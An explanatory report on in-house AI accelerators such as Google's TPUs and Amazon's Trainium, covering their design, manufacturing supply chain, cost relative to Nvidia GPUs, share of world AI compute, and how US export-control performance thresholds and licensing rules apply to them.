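# Custom ASICs and XPUs: in-house AI chips and compute governance

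## What are custom ASICs and XPUs, and who makes them?

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of work. In AI, the term mostly refers to processors that large technology companies design, usually with outside help, to train and run neural networks in their own data centres. Google has used its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) since 2015. Amazon has Trainium, Meta has MTIA, Microsoft has Maia, and OpenAI is developing a chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom. Most other AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell to any permitted buyer.

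Governments that want to steer AI development have found chips easier to count and control than software. Using chips to steer AI is called compute governance. Many of its tools, especially export controls, developed around GPUs that cross a border or at least change hands, so they are harder to apply to chips that their designers keep. How much harder depends on what the chips can do, which companies handle them on the way to the data centre, and who uses them there.

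### The vocabulary

"GPU" and "ASIC" describe a chip's design, while "merchant" and "in-house" describe its distribution, but the industry mixes up the two. A GPU has thousands of small programmable cores, originally for drawing images, and handles graphics, scientific simulation and AI. A custom ASIC for AI gives up most of that range to fit in more neural-network arithmetic. A merchant chip is sold on the open market, whereas an in-house chip is one that a company designs, or has a supplier design, for machines it will run itself. The companies with in-house AI chips are mostly hyperscalers, the operators of very large cloud data centres. People use "custom ASIC" and "in-house chip" as synonyms because nearly all of these companies' in-house AI chips are custom ASICs, but Google could sell its TPUs to others without changing their design.

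"XPU" in its current sense is Broadcom's term for the AI accelerators it develops with customers. Broadcom is the largest of the design partners, the firms that turn a customer's chip architecture into something a factory can make. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Broadcom has confirmed six major XPU customers. The article names five of them: Google, OpenAI, Meta, ByteDance and Fujitsu.

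Some years earlier, Intel had used "XPU" as a general term for CPUs, GPUs, reprogrammable chips and other accelerators, with the X standing for any letter. An Intel XPU could therefore be an ordinary merchant chip. In news about custom AI chips, "XPU" usually has Broadcom's meaning.

### How a systolic array multiplies

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights set during training and adds up the products. Google designed the first TPU around a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add units through which numbers move in step.

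For example, suppose a grid of four units multiplies an input matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a weight matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each unit first loads one weight and keeps it, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The inputs then enter from the left. The top row receives 1 and then 3, and the bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one clock cycle later. On every cycle, each unit multiplies its weight by the input that has just arrived, adds the total from the unit above, and passes the new total down and the input to the right.

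| Beat | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The finished totals come out of the bottom row of the grid, which are 19 and 22 for the first row of the answer and 43 and 50 for the second. Each input was read from memory once and used in two multiplications. In a grid 256 units wide, it would be used in 256. The grid is designed this way because fetching a number from a large on-chip memory takes far more energy than multiplying it.

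The first TPU had just such a grid. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe an array of 256 × 256 units working on 8-bit whole numbers at 700 million beats per second. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so the peak speed was

256 × 256 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

Google had started the project in 2013, when it projected that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centres. Engineers designed and built the chip and had it running within 15 months. On Google's own workloads, it ran 15 to 30 times faster on average than the Intel processor and the Nvidia K80 GPU in the same data centres. Those products date from the mid-2010s, so the ratio doesn't apply to today's GPUs, but the reason for it is still relevant. Control logic takes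 up much of a general-purpose processor but covered only 2 percent of the TPU's surface, which left more room for arithmetic and memory.

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation. That is about 50 times the speed of the first TPU. Ironwood also reaches this speed in floating-point numbers, which training needs, while the first TPU handled only integers. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the chip from its main memory, has grown more than 200-fold, from 34 to 7,380 gigabytes per second. Jouppi and colleagues found that four of their six test applications left the first TPU's arithmetic units idle because weights did not arrive fast enough.

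In 2026 Google split its TPU line in two. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presents TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, which means running finished models. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, TPU 8t performs 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 10.1 quadrillion for TPU 8i, but TPU 8i has faster memory, at 8,601 gigabytes per second compared with 6,528.

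These speeds are not directly comparable with Ironwood's, because they are for 4-bit arithmetic and Ironwood's is for 8-bit. Chips multiply shorter numbers faster, but the gain varies by chip. Maia 200 runs about twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and Meta's MTIA 400 runs three times as fast. Vahdat's claim of nearly three times the computing performance per pod (a large group of chips that work as one machine) matches the ratio of 121 quintillion operations per second at 4 bits to Ironwood's 42.5 quintillion at 8 bits, so a customer who stays with 8-bit arithmetic should expect a smaller gain.

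### Why "application-specific" misleads

An application-specific integrated circuit can still be programmable. The "application" of even the first TPU was neural-network arithmetic in general. The chip had about a dozen instructions, including ones to read weights, multiply matrices and apply the simple function that follows each multiplication, and software combined them to run different networks. Google's programmers wrote their models in TensorFlow, a general machine-learning framework, and the same chip ran models for search ranking, translation, image recognition and the Go program AlphaGo.

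The first TPU could run neural networks but not train them, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. Later generations do both. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists support for PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks in which researchers write most models, and Vahdat notes that TPU 8t and 8i can each run various workloads despite their specialities. Amazon launched Trainium for training, but by December 2025 the chip was also doing a great deal of inference, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025).

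Google has used TPUs, which are custom ASICs, for its Gemini models for years. A governance rule that treated custom ASICs as too specialized to train or run a frontier model would therefore be wrong.

Chips instead specialise in how much arithmetic they can do relative to their memory speed. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored conversation again, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate the reply. In Amazon's newest system, Trainium3 processes the prompt and a companion chip, with fast memory on the same piece of silicon, generates the reply (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's own Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone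 and up to 2,200 on the pair.

### From Google's drawing board to Google's data centre

No hyperscaler makes its own chips. For the Ironwood TPU, Google's engineers decide the architecture, including the number of matrix units, the amount of memory and the kind of links to neighbouring chips. Broadcom then does the physical design, which is the layout of circuits and wiring that a factory needs. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the supply of AI chips, Broadcom also places the manufacturing orders and oversees production, and Google buys the TPUs from Broadcom. Even TPUs that only Google uses are therefore sold once before Google switches them on.

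The orders go to TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs). TSMC makes Ironwood's circuits with one of its 3-nanometre processes. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory in a single unit. TSMC's main process for this step is called CoWoS.

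According to Tom's Hardware, packaging has become a tighter bottleneck than making the chips. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 to at least 120,000 in 2026, and Nvidia had secured roughly 60 percent of the supply, compared with 15 percent for Broadcom. In-house chips and merchant GPUs therefore compete for the same packaging capacity. Once packaged, Ironwood chips are installed in liquid-cooled racks, with up to 9,216 chips in a pod.

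Google has recently begun to rely less on Broadcom. The Taiwanese firm MediaTek contributed to Ironwood, and NAND Research lists Broadcom as the design partner for TPU 8t and MediaTek for TPU 8i.

Amazon relies less on outside firms to design Trainium, its AI chip, than Google relies on Broadcom for its TPUs. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip-design company that Amazon bought in 2015, develops Trainium. Marvell, Broadcom's main rival in custom design, has partnered with Amazon on the chip, and industry analysts also credit Alchip, a Taiwanese design-services company, with physical design for recent generations. Amazon can therefore move work between suppliers while keeping the core of the design in-house. A regulator could get complete order records for most TPUs from Broadcom alone, but the equivalent information for Trainium is held mainly by Amazon itself and TSMC.

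### The current programmes

The speeds below are peaks under ideal conditions, in trillions of 8-bit operations per second. The Ironwood figures are Google Cloud's own, and the others come from Tom's Hardware. For comparison, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reaches about 5,000.

| Programme | Design partner | Newest generation in service | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
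| Google TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | Ironwood | 4,614 | 7.4 | Training and inference |
| Amazon Trainium | Marvell and Alchip, under Annapurna | Trainium3 | 2,517 | 4.9 | Training and inference |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | MTIA 200 (speed and bandwidth are for MTIA 400, announced March 2026) | 6,000 | 9.2 | Inference |
| Microsoft Maia | Marvell | Maia 200 | over 5,000 | 7.0 | Inference |
| OpenAI's chip | Broadcom | None as of May 2026; first deployment planned for the second half of the year | – | – | Inference at first, according to press reports |

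The MTIA row is the least certain. Tom's Hardware gives the chip's bandwidth in terabits rather than terabytes, which would make it one-eighth as high. That would be implausibly slow for a chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM, so terabytes is almost certainly the right unit. By spring 2026, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to run inference for Facebook and Instagram, and it planned a new chip about every six months. It still trained its largest models on Nvidia hardware.

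Announced chips are easy to confuse with working ones in this field. Google added two eighth-generation systems, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, in November 2026, bringing the year's total to four (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). In mid-November, Google Cloud still marked all four "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU a customer could rent without special arrangements. In December 2026, Amazon opened Trainium3SR only as a limited preview at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference.

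Amazon has delayed Trainium4 and raised its performance targets. When Amazon announced the chip in December 2025, it planned a release in late 2026 or early 2027, with four times Trainium3's memory bandwidth and six times its speed at 4 bits. A year later, Amazon was aiming for the second half of 2027, with five times the bandwidth and ten times the computing performance, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026).

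### Maia and Dojo

Custom chip projects can run into worse problems than delays. Microsoft's first AI chip, Maia 100, reached production but saw little use. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft had designed it more for image processing than for generative AI, and that it never ran production AI services at scale. Even a fully programmable chip can have the wrong balance of hardware resources for models that arrive after its design is fixed.

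Microsoft changed the design of its Maia 200 chip midway through development because OpenAI, whose models the chip was to run, asked for alterations. These made the design unstable in simulation. Staff were also leaving the chip team, and the project fell about six months behind. Microsoft deployed Maia 200 in January 2026, and it now runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft still buys chips from Nvidia and AMD.

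In August 2025 Tesla disbanded the team behind Dojo, its project to build its own training chips. Dojo had produced the D1, an unusual chip with 354 cores in a mesh and 50 billion transistors. The lead architect, Peter Bannon, left, and about 20 engineers founded a start-up, DensityAI. Elon Musk said the reason was that "all paths converged to AI6", a later Tesla chip for inference that Samsung is to manufacture. For training, Tesla returned to relying on Nvidia.

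Three chips at two companies are too few to estimate a failure rate. But they suggest that money and access to TSMC are not enough, and that the hard part is predicting what models will look like in two or three years. Google and Amazon have had many chip generations in which a wrong prediction did little harm.

### When the in-house chip leaves the house

Google and Amazon have the most mature programmes, but the "in-house" label fits their chips least well because both companies rent them out. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to using up to one million of Google's TPUs in what was then Google Cloud's largest deal. That same month, Anthropic was using roughly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana. OpenAI has arranged to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity while it develops its own chip with Broadcom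 and runs models on Microsoft's chips. Meta, which had its own MTIA chips in service and had ordered millions of Nvidia chips, entered talks with Google in February 2026 about a multi-billion-dollar deployment of TPUs.

Outside demand has begun to shape the hardware. ServeTheHome (2026) reported that Google's engineers, speaking at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, presented the eighth-generation TPUs as designs for cloud customers as well as for Google's own workloads. Customers can rent TPU 8t and 8i as "bare metal", with direct access to the hardware and without Google's virtualisation software. Amazon's Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's chip-to-chip link, so that Amazon can put Trainium and GPU servers in common racks.

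A chip designer that rents out its chips keeps them in its own buildings, where it can cut off a customer. Amazon now intends to sell its chips, and would lose that control over the ones it sells. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) traces the decision to a December 2025 reorganisation that moved Annapurna out of the cloud division and gave it its own profit-and-loss account. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that customers kept asking for Trainium outside Amazon's cloud. A Chinese-language account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), gives the end of 2027 as his date for offering it. A Trainium could then sit in a data centre that Amazon neither owns nor runs, as an Nvidia GPU can.

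## Are in-house chips cheaper, and do they reduce dependence on Nvidia?

Google pays about half as much for an Ironwood TPU as Nvidia charges for a GPU of similar speed. Most of the difference is profit margin, and a smaller part comes from cheaper manufacturing. Google and Amazon still buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, and their own chips depend on the same factories and memory as Nvidia's.

### What a TPU costs beside a GPU

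Chip companies rarely disclose what they charge large customers, so outsiders estimate prices from the cost of the parts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database adds up the processor, the memory, the packaging, and a remainder for circuit boards, power delivery and testing. By this method, Ironwood (TPU v7) costs $4,600–5,500 to make, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400. Gross margin, the share of the selling price left after manufacturing cost, then gives the price:

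price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

Epoch estimates Broadcom's margin on TPUs at about 60 percent and uses a margin of 75–80 percent for Nvidia. The table applies each margin to both chips and rounds the TPU's cost to $5,000.

| Chip | Cost to make | At Broadcom's margin (60%) | At Nvidia's margin (75–80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU v7 | $5,000 | $12,500 | $20,000–25,000 |
| B200 | $6,400 | $16,000 | $25,600–32,000 |

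Google pays roughly $12,500 for each TPU, while a B200 buyer pays about $25,600–32,000. More than half of that gap would disappear if Broadcom charged Nvidia's margin, and about three-quarters or more would disappear if Nvidia charged Broadcom's. Still, about $7,500 of the price Google pays for each TPU is Broadcom's gross profit.

These prices are uncertain. Epoch considers any Broadcom margin from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which would put the TPU's price between $10,000 and $14,300. Other analysts' estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. The B200 figure may be too low. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and Epoch trusts reported prices more than its own estimate from component costs.

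Amazon does more of the chip design itself than Google does, and its partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that Epoch cites, estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. An H100, Nvidia's previous flagship, sells for more than $20,000 and is about 1.5 times as fast.

### From price per chip to price per computation

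Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips of different speeds by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and a B200 as about 2.5. By this measure, the TPU costs about $5,400 per H100-equivalent, compared with $10,200–12,800 for the B200.

The H100-equivalent unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100 even though it has a similar amount of memory, so the conversion undervalues it for work limited by memory. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed.

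Utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in real work, can also reverse the comparison. At the lower B200 price, the TPU loses its advantage if its utilisation is only about 53 percent of the GPU's. Raising utilisation takes programmers, whose salaries are not included in the chip's price.

The price also excludes networking, servers, cooling and buildings, which cost about the same for either chip and so shrink the relative saving. If these added an illustrative $15,000 per chip, the cost per H100-equivalent would be about $12,000 for the TPU and $16,200 for the B200, and the TPU would have to reach 74 percent of the B200's utilisation to break even.

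Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, claims a larger saving for complete workloads. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, he told investors in September 2026 that Jalapeno, the chip Broadcom developed with OpenAI, could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Broadcom sells the chip, so the claim needs confirmation from a customer.

### How many chips pay for a design

The design of a chip costs the same whether the company builds a thousand or a million of them. The break-even number is

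chips needed = design cost ÷ saving per chip.

Reliable figures for the design cost of these chips are hard to find, so this example assumes $1 billion for engineers, test runs and software. A company that saves $13,000 per chip would break even at about 77,000 chips. If Nvidia responded by cutting the B200's price by a fifth, from $25,600 to about $20,500, the saving would fall to about $8,000 per chip and the break-even point would rise to about 125,000 chips.

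Amazon has installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, far more than either number. A company that needed 20,000 chips would save only $260 million and would do better to buy GPUs. The design cost also has to be paid again for every generation, and a chip that sees little use, as Microsoft's Maia 100 did, may never save enough to cover it.

### Counting TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, but the purchases show up in Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. About 65 percent came from XPUs and most of the rest from networking chips. Epoch estimates that Google accounted for about 90 percent of the XPU revenue:

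$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 ≈ $12 billion.

TPU generations differ greatly in price, so the number of chips that sum would buy depends on the generation. The table shows what $12 billion would buy if Google spent it all on one generation, using Epoch's median prices and Google's published speeds. It includes TPU v5e for contrast, though Epoch believes that chip went out of production around the end of 2024.

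| Generation | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.2 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 | 2.3 million |

The number of chips differs almost threefold between v6e and v7, but total computing power differs by only about 15 percent. The estimate of computing power depends much more on when Google is assumed to have stopped buying older chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to switch to new generations sooner and made some changes to margins. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revision raised the TPUs' estimated computing power by 36 percent but their estimated number by only 5 percent.

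This method is becoming harder to use. Broadcom has begun selling TPUs for Anthropic's use, so Google's share of Broadcom's XPU revenue will fall even if Google's own purchases grow. MediaTek also works on the TPU programme, and any chips Google buys through it are missing from Broadcom's revenue. How the two companies divide the work is unclear. NAND Research lists MediaTek as the partner for TPU 8i, but CRN reports that Broadcom has begun shipping that chip.

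Amazon's chips are even harder to count from outside. Epoch first estimated, from satellite images and company statements, that two Amazon campuses held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled that number up to 2.5 million using guesses about how much of Amazon's fleet the two sites held. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had "landed" 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its estimate by 44 percent. The campus count was plausible, but the guesses about the rest of the fleet were too high.

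### Who owns the world's AI computing power

By the end of 2025, chip companies had delivered AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those came from Google's TPUs. The other large hyperscalers got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips. Together, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

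In-house chips supplied about a quarter of the total. Trainium2 contributed about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon's older chips added at most about 0.2 million. Including TPUs, the in-house sum is about 5 million. The uncertainty in the TPU estimate alone means the share could be anywhere from 20 to 28 percent. The true share is slightly higher because Epoch does not count Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

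An estimate of world computing power based on Nvidia's sales alone would leave out that quarter, as well as AMD's and Huawei's chips. It would also misstate how much each company owns. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13 percent, and Google and Amazon for about 9 percent each. Ranking companies by their Nvidia purchases would put Google well behind Microsoft and miss about four-fifths of Google's computing power.

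### In-house chips in forecasts

Forecasters can avoid this gap by starting from total spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that hyperscalers' capital spending is growing by about 70 percent a year and that chips deliver about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power grows about 2.2 times a year, and Epoch's own range is two to three times. The spending includes in-house chips, so the forecast covers them without a separate count. But if hyperscalers spend more of their budgets on cheaper in-house chips, computing power per dollar will rise faster than the historical 30 percent.

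Another method is to forecast production by customer. Morgan Stanley does this for CoWoS packaging, which nearly all of these chips need. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the bank's forecast of demand in thousands of wafers.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,200 | 54% |
| All other customers | 604 | 1,482 | 145% |
| Total | 1,384 | 2,682 | 94% |
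| Nvidia's share | 56% | 45% | |

Morgan Stanley expects total demand almost to double in 2027, whereas it would rise by 54 percent if everyone grew as fast as Nvidia. Not all of the difference is due to in-house chips. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the bank expects AMD to gain share because AI agents need more processors. Wafers are also an imperfect measure of AI computing power, since Nvidia uses some of its allocation for general-purpose processors and network switches.

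Estimates for individual companies can have the same problem. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres into computing power using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. This method was reasonable through 2025, when OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia hardware. It will work less well in 2027, when Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno chips.

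### Broadcom's revenue since then

Epoch's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and Broadcom's sales have grown quickly since. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. According to CRN, XPUs made up 73 percent of AI chip revenue in the August quarter. That is about $12 billion, as much as Google spent on TPUs in all of Broadcom's 2025 financial year.

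Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to be $58 billion in the 2026 financial year, about $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028. These totals include networking chips and are based on shipments. Tan warned that customers might not have data centres ready for all the chips when they arrive. Part of the demand also depends on borrowed money. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and closed the first $35 billion of financing in June.

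Anthropic will be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 if Tan's forecast holds. Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs for Anthropic that year, up from 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch counts every TPU as Google's and says it will have to revisit that rule.

### What Google still needs from Nvidia

A company can depend on Nvidia for chips, for an acceptable price or for software. In-house chips have helped Google most with price. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so Google's 9 percent share comes to roughly $18 billion, more than the $12 billion it spent on TPUs. The Nvidia figure, unlike the TPU figure, includes networking equipment. Still, TPUs probably gave Google more than twice as much new computing power as Nvidia chips did, for less money.

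Google cannot yet get all the chips it needs from its own programme. Epoch cites an industry analyst who says a shortage of TPUs has forced Google to buy many Nvidia GPUs. In 2024 Google ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, worth about $15 billion.

The software dependence comes mainly from customers. Most AI programmers know CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and moving a CUDA program to another chip takes work. Google can do that work once for its own models and spread the cost over millions of chips, but it cannot make its cloud customers do the same. Nvidia's chips are still the most popular with those customers, so Epoch thinks Google and Amazon would risk losing cloud business if they sharply cut their Nvidia purchases. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in open AI research papers, finds that Nvidia is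 still the default among researchers too.

### The suppliers they all share

In-house chips do not reduce dependence on companies further up the supply chain. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they mostly had to outbid each other for packaging and memory.

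Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory then took its place. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Memory rose from 52 percent of the four companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. A company that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's margin but still has to pay the memory makers.

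Packaging and advanced processors were in short supply again by the autumn of 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still had the largest allocations of TSMC's advanced capacity, although Amazon had gained some for its own chips. Other packaging firms are expanding, but *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (DIGITIMES, 2026) forecasts that TSMC's packaging will be used in 85.8 percent of 2027's high-end AI accelerators, which it puts at 26 million.

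While these shortages last, making one more TPU may mean making one fewer GPU. If so, growth in TPU sales changes who has computing power and what they pay for it more than it changes the world's total supply.

### Do in-house chips erode Nvidia's position or add to it?

The argument that in-house chips reduce dependence on Nvidia rests on market share and on who is buying. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS demand to fall by 11 percentage points in a single year. OpenAI, which built its business on Nvidia GPUs, now has its own chip, and Anthropic is ordering gigawatts of TPU capacity. Both companies also have a stronger bargaining position with Nvidia than a company with no alternative.

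Nvidia's sales, however, have kept growing alongside those of in-house chips. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026 was 75 percent higher than a year earlier. Epoch estimates that Google and Amazon accounted for a slightly larger share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 than in 2024, even as they expanded their own chip programmes. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to need 54 percent more packaging in 2027. One explanation is that hyperscalers want more chips than manufacturers can make, and they use their own for work they know well and GPUs for cloud customers and everything else.

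Through 2026 the evidence fits the second view better, because Nvidia is selling more to these customers, which a company losing them does not usually do. But shortages make this a weak test. When buyers take every chip available, Nvidia can lose market share without selling fewer chips or cutting prices. If memory and packaging become plentiful, hyperscalers will be able to build as many of their own chips as they like, and Nvidia will find it harder to defend its 75–80 percent margin against a supplier that accepts 60 percent.

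## Do export controls reach in-house chips?

US export controls cover Google's and Amazon's chips on the same terms as Nvidia's, because the rules define a restricted chip by its performance. But a company needs a licence only to send a chip abroad, or to move it or change its use or user once it is there, and a hyperscaler can keep many of its own chips in the United States. Chinese companies that design their own chips face much tighter control, because US rules also apply to the foundries that would make those chips.

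### How the rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It first restricted AI chips in October 2022 and then found that some chips just outside its limits could train models nearly as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) therefore rewrote 3A090, the entry for these chips on its control list. The new criteria use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

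TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied.

Advertised speeds already include the factor of 2, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 8, so it falls under 3A090.a.

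Google's first TPU would score only 92 × 8 = 736. The current chips are far above the limit:

Ironwood: 4,614 × 8 = 36,912

Trainium3: 2,517 × 8 = 20,136

A chip's official TPP is its highest score in any number format, excluding the higher speeds some chips reach when many of the numbers are zero. Ironwood runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so its score is the same in both. Trainium3 performs 671 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 10,736, and is no faster at 4 bits than at 8.

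TF32 is the one format that could change Trainium3's score. It stores each number in 32 bits but multiplies only 19 of them. Amazon lists 671 trillion operations per second for TF32 too, which gives 12,749 if BIS counts 19 bits and 21,472 if it counts 32. The higher figure would exceed the limit of 21,000 in a later rule. However, the definition refers to the inputs to the multiplication, which favours 19 bits and leaves the chip's TPP at 20,136.

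### What triggers a licence

An export is a shipment out of the United States. The rules also cover shipments from one foreign country to another and changes of use or user within a foreign country. A company that sends a chip to its own foreign data centre is exporting it, even though the owner stays the same. Manufacture by TSMC in Taiwan does not exempt the chips, because US jurisdiction extends to advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools.

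The table applies the rules in force since November 2026 to an Ironwood or Trainium3. "Chinese company" includes any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

| What Google or Amazon does with the chip | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Installs it in its own US data centre | No |
| Ships it to its own data centre in Germany | No, unless large Chinese customers will use it |
| Ships it to its own data centre in Singapore | No, on the same condition, but the shipper must report it |
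| Ships it to its own data centre in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Rents it to a Chinese company from a US data centre | No |
| Rents it to a Chinese company from a foreign data centre | Yes, above a threshold of 12 million TPP |
| Sells it to a Chinese company anywhere abroad | Yes |

BIS added Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil to its licensing list in November because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports. A local data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, now needs a licence for chips that Google could send to its own building nearby without one. The exemption does not extend to Saudi Arabia, which was already on the list.

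For sales, export controls depend more on where the buyer is headquartered than on where it is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a supplier needs a license to sell to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, even in a country that is otherwise unrestricted.

### Could Amazon sell Trainium3 to China?

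Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any application to send an advanced AI chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
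| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Trainium3 | 20,136 | 4,900 | Yes |
| Ironwood | 36,912 | 7,380 | No |
| Maia 200 | over 40,000 | 7,000 | No |

BIS had merchant chips in mind and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia GPUs from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

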